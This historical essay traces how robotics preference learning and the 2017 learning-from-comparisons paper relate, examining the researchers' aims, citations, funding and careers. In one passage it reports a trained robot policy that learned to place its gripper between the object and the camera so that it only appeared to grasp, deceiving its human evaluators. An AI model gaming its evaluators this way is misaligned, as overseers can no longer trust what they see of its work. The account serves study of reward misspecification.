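| Christiano and colleagues, standard tasks | The researchers | Human answers, simulated answers and the programmed reward | Programmed reward earned for a given number of answers |
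| Christiano and colleagues, new behaviours | The researchers | No comparison | Videos |

The robotics groups treated the teacher's experience as part of the result. They measured how hard people pushed the robot or how long they took, and asked them whether they felt understood. Christiano and colleagues measured how well the policy performed relative to the number of answers it received. They also recorded how long the contractors took to answer, but they report no survey asking whether the contractors found the work tiring or thought the policy had learned what they meant.

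A method can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other. When two weights were wrong, Losey's robot learned a better reward function by updating one weight at a time, but people pushed just as hard. Bajcsy's learning robot improved on both, reducing people's effort and coming closer to the goal.

The studies also differ in how many people teach one reward function. Each Baxter user trained a robot for themselves, whereas several contractors could contribute to the reward function for the same game. Palan and colleagues make the same distinction, contrasting the personal reward their method learns for each user with the collective one learned in other researchers' earlier Atari project. When contractors disagree, the game's reward model is a compromise between their preferences, so a good score doesn't mean that any particular contractor would be satisfied.

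None of these studies had the same people teach the same task by demonstration, comparison and correction, so we can't rank the three methods by how tiring they are or how much a robot learns per minute of a person's time.

The participants were also an unusual group. The Cornell users were undergraduates, and 21 of the 22 participants in the two Berkeley studies of physical corrections had technical backgrounds. The oldest was 34. Such people may be better than most at guessing what a robot has inferred from a push. The contractors were closer to ordinary users, but the paper doesn't give their number, and they worked at a screen with no robot beside them.

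Participants in the Berkeley studies also dealt with only two or three features, all easy to understand, such as the height of a cup. Losey and colleagues warn that real tasks will involve more features, some of which won't be intuitive to the person correcting the robot.

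## What the papers, citations and funding show about motives

The documents of the time only partly support the common account that the roboticists wanted machines ordinary people could use, while the researchers behind the 2017 paper feared the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI and DeepMind did present the 2017 paper as safety research, but the researchers also wanted a method that untrained people could use. On the robotics side, one of the main documents has "safe" in its title, and a funder concerned about advanced AI helped pay for the work on physical corrections.

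### The roboticists' stated aims

Jain and colleagues begin by noting that robots with many-jointed arms had succeeded mainly in factories, where they repeat the same motions. In a shop or a home, these robots move badly because they have no model of what people prefer. Jain and colleagues wanted users without expertise to be able to teach the robots, and they hoped their user study would encourage others to build such robots. They also suggested applying the method to cars that learn from a driver's steering. The dangers they mention are ordinary, such as a knife passing close to a customer.

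Bajcsy and colleagues aimed to reduce human effort. Their robot's reward includes a penalty for the person's effort, and they summarise their results as better performance with less human effort. They also describe a problem that AI safety researchers would recognise. A robot that carries a mug too high may be following its objective perfectly, and the person has to step in because the objective is wrong. But the accidents they mention are a broken mug and a spilt glass of water, and they cite no work on the risks of AI.

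The common account fits Sadigh least well. The stated goal of her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, is to bring robots into society safely and reliably, and her examples are cars, medical robots and robots in the home. She wanted mathematical guarantees that such machines would behave correctly. In one chapter, a car has learned a slightly wrong reward function for a nearby driver. Given a limit on the error, Sadigh searches for the driver's actions that would give the car the lowest reward under its own reward function, which typically includes safety. An error in a learned reward is therefore a safety problem in her work, although the harm is a collision.

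Her chapter on active queries and the conference paper by Sadigh and colleagues both point to the difficulty of demonstrating what one wants, a reason closer to the one Jain's group gives.

Sadigh cites AI safety research only in her final chapter. She cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others, and a 2015 open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, by Stuart Russell and others, for concerns about software errors, cyber-attacks and the safety of systems that use AI. She then lists challenges that include specifying what an object-recognition program should do, verifying a system that keeps learning, and modelling people who don't act rationally in a car accident. Some of this material comes from a paper on verified AI that she and her two advisers released in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*. The page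 numbers in her bibliography show that she cites neither the agenda nor the letter in the chapter on active queries, so we have no sign that they were her reason for that work.

### The 2017 paper and its announcements

Christiano and colleagues also start with household robots, using the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is hard to write a reward function for such a task, and a simple one may give a high reward to behaviour that nobody wanted. They connect this problem with recent concerns about misalignment between AI systems' goals and human values.

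The 2017 paper cites three works for these concerns. The first is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about the risks of machines far more capable than people. The second is Russell's 2016 *Scientific American* article, "Should we fear supersmart robots?" The third is *Concrete Problems*, two of whose six authors, Amodei and Christiano, also co-wrote the 2017 paper. The paper cites *Concrete Problems* again when it describes the bizarre behavior of a policy trained on a partly learned reward.

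Apart from these passages, the paper contains little about danger. Its last sentence expresses the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". The main text never uses the word "safety" and doesn't mention catastrophe. The researchers list four requirements for a solution:

- It should work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.
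- Non-experts should be able to teach the system.
- It should scale to large problems.
- It should need little feedback.

Jain's group could have written all of these except the third, and scale is what Christiano and colleagues call their key contribution.

The announcements are much more explicit about safety. OpenAI begins by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. It describes the research as representative of its safety team's work, invites readers to join that team, and says it will continue to work with DeepMind on long-term AI safety. It also reports a failure of the kind that worries safety researchers, in which a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines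 to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also argues that comparisons are convenient. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one they got from less than an hour of comparisons. So a programmer could specify the backflip by hand, although the paper says it was unclear how.

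DeepMind's announcement combines the two aims. Leike and colleagues mention the company's technical AI safety team and recommend *Concrete Problems* as background reading, but they describe the main result as a way for people with no technical experience to teach a complex goal. They also say that the method needs several hundred to several thousand comparisons, and that this number will have to fall before it can solve real-world problems. This shows more concern for the person's effort than the paper does, which suggests there is little to gain from asking fewer questions.

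Private motives are hard to infer from any of these texts. Researchers write introductions to persuade reviewers that a problem matters, and someone who fears a catastrophe may leave that fear out of a conference paper because it would seem speculative. A company may stress safety to improve its reputation or attract recruits. Letters, drafts and project proposals from before June 2017 would be better evidence of why the researchers chose this project.

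Some evidence of a safety motive is harder to explain as mere presentation. Both companies' safety teams did the work, and Amodei and Christiano had published a safety agenda a year earlier, before they had this result to promote. Safety was therefore very probably one purpose of the 2017 paper, but we have no good evidence that it was the only one.

### Who cited whom

If one group had built on another's work, we would expect its papers to cite that work. Two more papers, both mainly by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, help to connect the groups. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, treats reward learning as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by the same four researchers and Smitha Milli, studies what a robot should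 conclude from a reward function that a designer has written badly.

The table shows which earlier works each group cited.

| Citing work | Wilson (2012) | Akrour (2012) | Jain (2015) | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | *Concrete Problems* (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | No | (same work) | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
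| Sadigh, summer 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bajcsy and colleagues, November 2017 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the other four works cites the 2017 paper.

The strongest evidence is for a shared influence on the Cornell robots and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's. Jain and colleagues, at Cornell, also discuss Wilson's method, and describe their own as an advance because it models the user as maximising a utility. Two of Wilson's co-authors, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, later published on coactive learning themselves. The 2017 paper's references don't suggest that it built on the Cornell work.

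The 2017 paper doesn't cite Jain, but its authors may still have known about the Cornell robots. Their survey of earlier work concentrates on reinforcement learning from ratings and rankings. Jain's robots used a planner instead, so the authors may have considered that work part of another field. People also pick up ideas from talks and colleagues without remembering where they heard them.

The simplest explanation for the similarity between the 2017 paper and Sadigh and colleagues' paper is that the two groups worked in parallel. The papers appeared in June and July 2017, so each group had probably finished most of its work before it could read the other's. The groups had also read some of the same literature. Sadigh's dissertation and the 2017 paper both cite Wilson, Akrour and Daniel.

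The link from coactive learning to physical corrections is more direct. Bajcsy and colleagues cite Jain's journal article and explain that their update would be the same as the coactive one if the person corrected a single point of the path. However, they derived their rule from a model of how people push, and were pleased that this led to a similar formula. They compared their work with the Cornell work, which is weaker evidence of influence than if they had started from it. They had five months to add a reference to the 2017 paper but little need for one, since their subject was what happens when someone pushes a robot.

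*Inverse Reward Design* is the clearest case of work that combines robotics methods with AI safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the idea that human behaviour is evidence about a reward, citing Jain's work as an example. They then argue that a written reward function is likewise only evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths and forgets that it might encounter lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the tests don't show that lava is harmless. The robot samples reward functions that fit the tests, plans for the worst of them, and avoids the lava.

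The paper calls this failure a negative side effect, a term from *Concrete Problems*. It also acknowledges that its robot is too cautious, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. It describes its work as a contribution to value alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In 2017, this group treated preference learning in robotics and AI safety research as part of the same subject.

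Later papers that cite both the 2017 paper and Sadigh's, such as the one by Torne and colleagues, can make the two lines of work look more connected than they were. These citations show that researchers now use both papers as sources, but not whether either group knew of the other's work at the time.

### Who paid for the work

The US Army Research Office, Microsoft and the National Science Foundation supported the Cornell work. Christiano and colleagues name no outside grant and thank their employers, OpenAI and DeepMind, for a supportive environment. Bajcsy and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Open Philanthropy Project.

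Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money came from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them prioritize preventing global catastrophes, including ones that advanced AI might cause.

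In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, under Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) classed the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, and hoped that an academic centre would help to establish AI safety as a field. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the same sum. The grant was about three quarters of what Open Philanthropy had given to the issue by that October, according to figures in Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five more years.

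The centre's subject was close to the roboticists' existing work. Conn (2016) explained in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the centre would develop ways for AI systems and robots to learn what a person really wants, instead of relying on their initial programming. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation all helped to fund *Inverse Reward Design*.

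CHAI counted the study of physical corrections as work by one of its own researchers. In its notice *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017), it calls Dragan its "co-PI", or co-principal investigator. The notice only reprints the paper's abstract and doesn't explain how research on a robot carrying a cup relates to advanced AI.

This funding is a problem for the common account, because money meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI supported a typical usability study. It doesn't show that Bajcsy or Losey shared the funder's worries, just as the Air Force money doesn't show that they had military aims. They say that four sources each funded part of the work, but not which part. Three were from the US government: the Air Force money, a National Science Foundation award, and the foundation's graduate fellowship programme, which had supported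 Losey since 2014, two years before CHAI existed.

Open Philanthropy also made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, so it funded both sides of the supposed divide, presumably because it thought both could help with the same problem.

The researchers' later careers fit the common account better. Amodei and Tom Brown, who also worked on the 2017 paper, helped found the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center that year, and Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2024. Most of the roboticists stayed in robotics. Losey went to Virginia Tech, Bajcsy to Carnegie Mellon, and Sadigh to Stanford, where she was the primary adviser for Bıyık's (2022) dissertation. Dragan is an important exception, since she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. But a job taken seven years later is poor evidence of what someone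 was thinking in 2017, when AI safety was a much smaller field with fewer jobs.

### Where the ideas came from

The dates suggest that this research came from an academic lineage that didn't depend on worries about catastrophe. Wilson's and Akrour's papers appeared in 2012 and the first Cornell paper in 2013, before *Concrete Problems*, CHAI or Bostrom's book. The basic idea is older. Economists had long inferred people's preferences from their choices, and the Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952.

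Supporters of this view can also explain why the work grew in scale when it did. The two reinforcement learning algorithms in the 2017 paper dated from 2015 and 2016, so nobody could have run the same experiments in 2012. Christiano and colleagues place their work in a recent trend, in which others had already extended inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning to large neural networks. Somebody would probably have done the same for comparisons before long, although this can't be tested.

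But the lineage doesn't explain why safety teams at two companies did this work. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, and Wilson's had used only simulated answers. The 2017 researchers went on to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games played from the screen. These choices make more sense for researchers who expected reinforcement learning to produce very powerful systems, and wanted a way to give those systems goals, than for researchers who wanted a convenient household robot. Atari games already have scores, and a robot in a kitchen can't practise for thousands of hours.

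This is the best argument that concern about advanced AI motivated the scaling up, but it isn't conclusive, because ambition would have led to the same choice. Christiano and colleagues also write that learning goals from people would greatly expand the possible impact of deep reinforcement learning, which researchers with no interest in safety could have wanted too. Atari games and simulated robots were the standard tests at the time, so anyone who wanted to impress the field would have used them.

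At Berkeley, the roboticists and the safety researchers were hardly separate groups, though both explanations treat them that way. Dragan co-wrote the papers on active queries and physical corrections, *Inverse Reward Design*, and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Christiano's group cites. Russell co-wrote the article on supersmart robots and the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh, Bajcsy and Christiano all cite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list Abbeel as affiliated with both OpenAI and Berkeley.

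John Schulman's work also appears on both sides. With Abbeel and others, he wrote the trajectory optimiser that planned the paths of Bajcsy's robot and the algorithm that trained the simulated robots in the 2017 paper. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. People moved between laboratories too. Losey, a student at Rice University, visited a Berkeley robotics laboratory from May to August 2017, according to the notes for a 2018 interview with Bajcsy and colleagues.

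A researcher in such a community could see a badly placed mug and a misaligned AI system as examples of the same problem, a machine with the wrong objective. This would explain why CHAI saw no need to justify listing the study, and why documents from the same few years mention both convenience and safety.

The Berkeley connection is a limited explanation. It can't account for the Cornell work, which began earlier. Jain's group did cite Dragan, but for research on making a robot's movements easy for people to read. Colleagues also don't necessarily share motives. Sadigh worked closely with Dragan, yet in her dissertation she approaches safety mainly through mathematical verification, the subject of her 2016 paper with her advisers. Neither Sadigh nor Bajcsy cites the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, although Dragan co-wrote it and worked closely with both of them.
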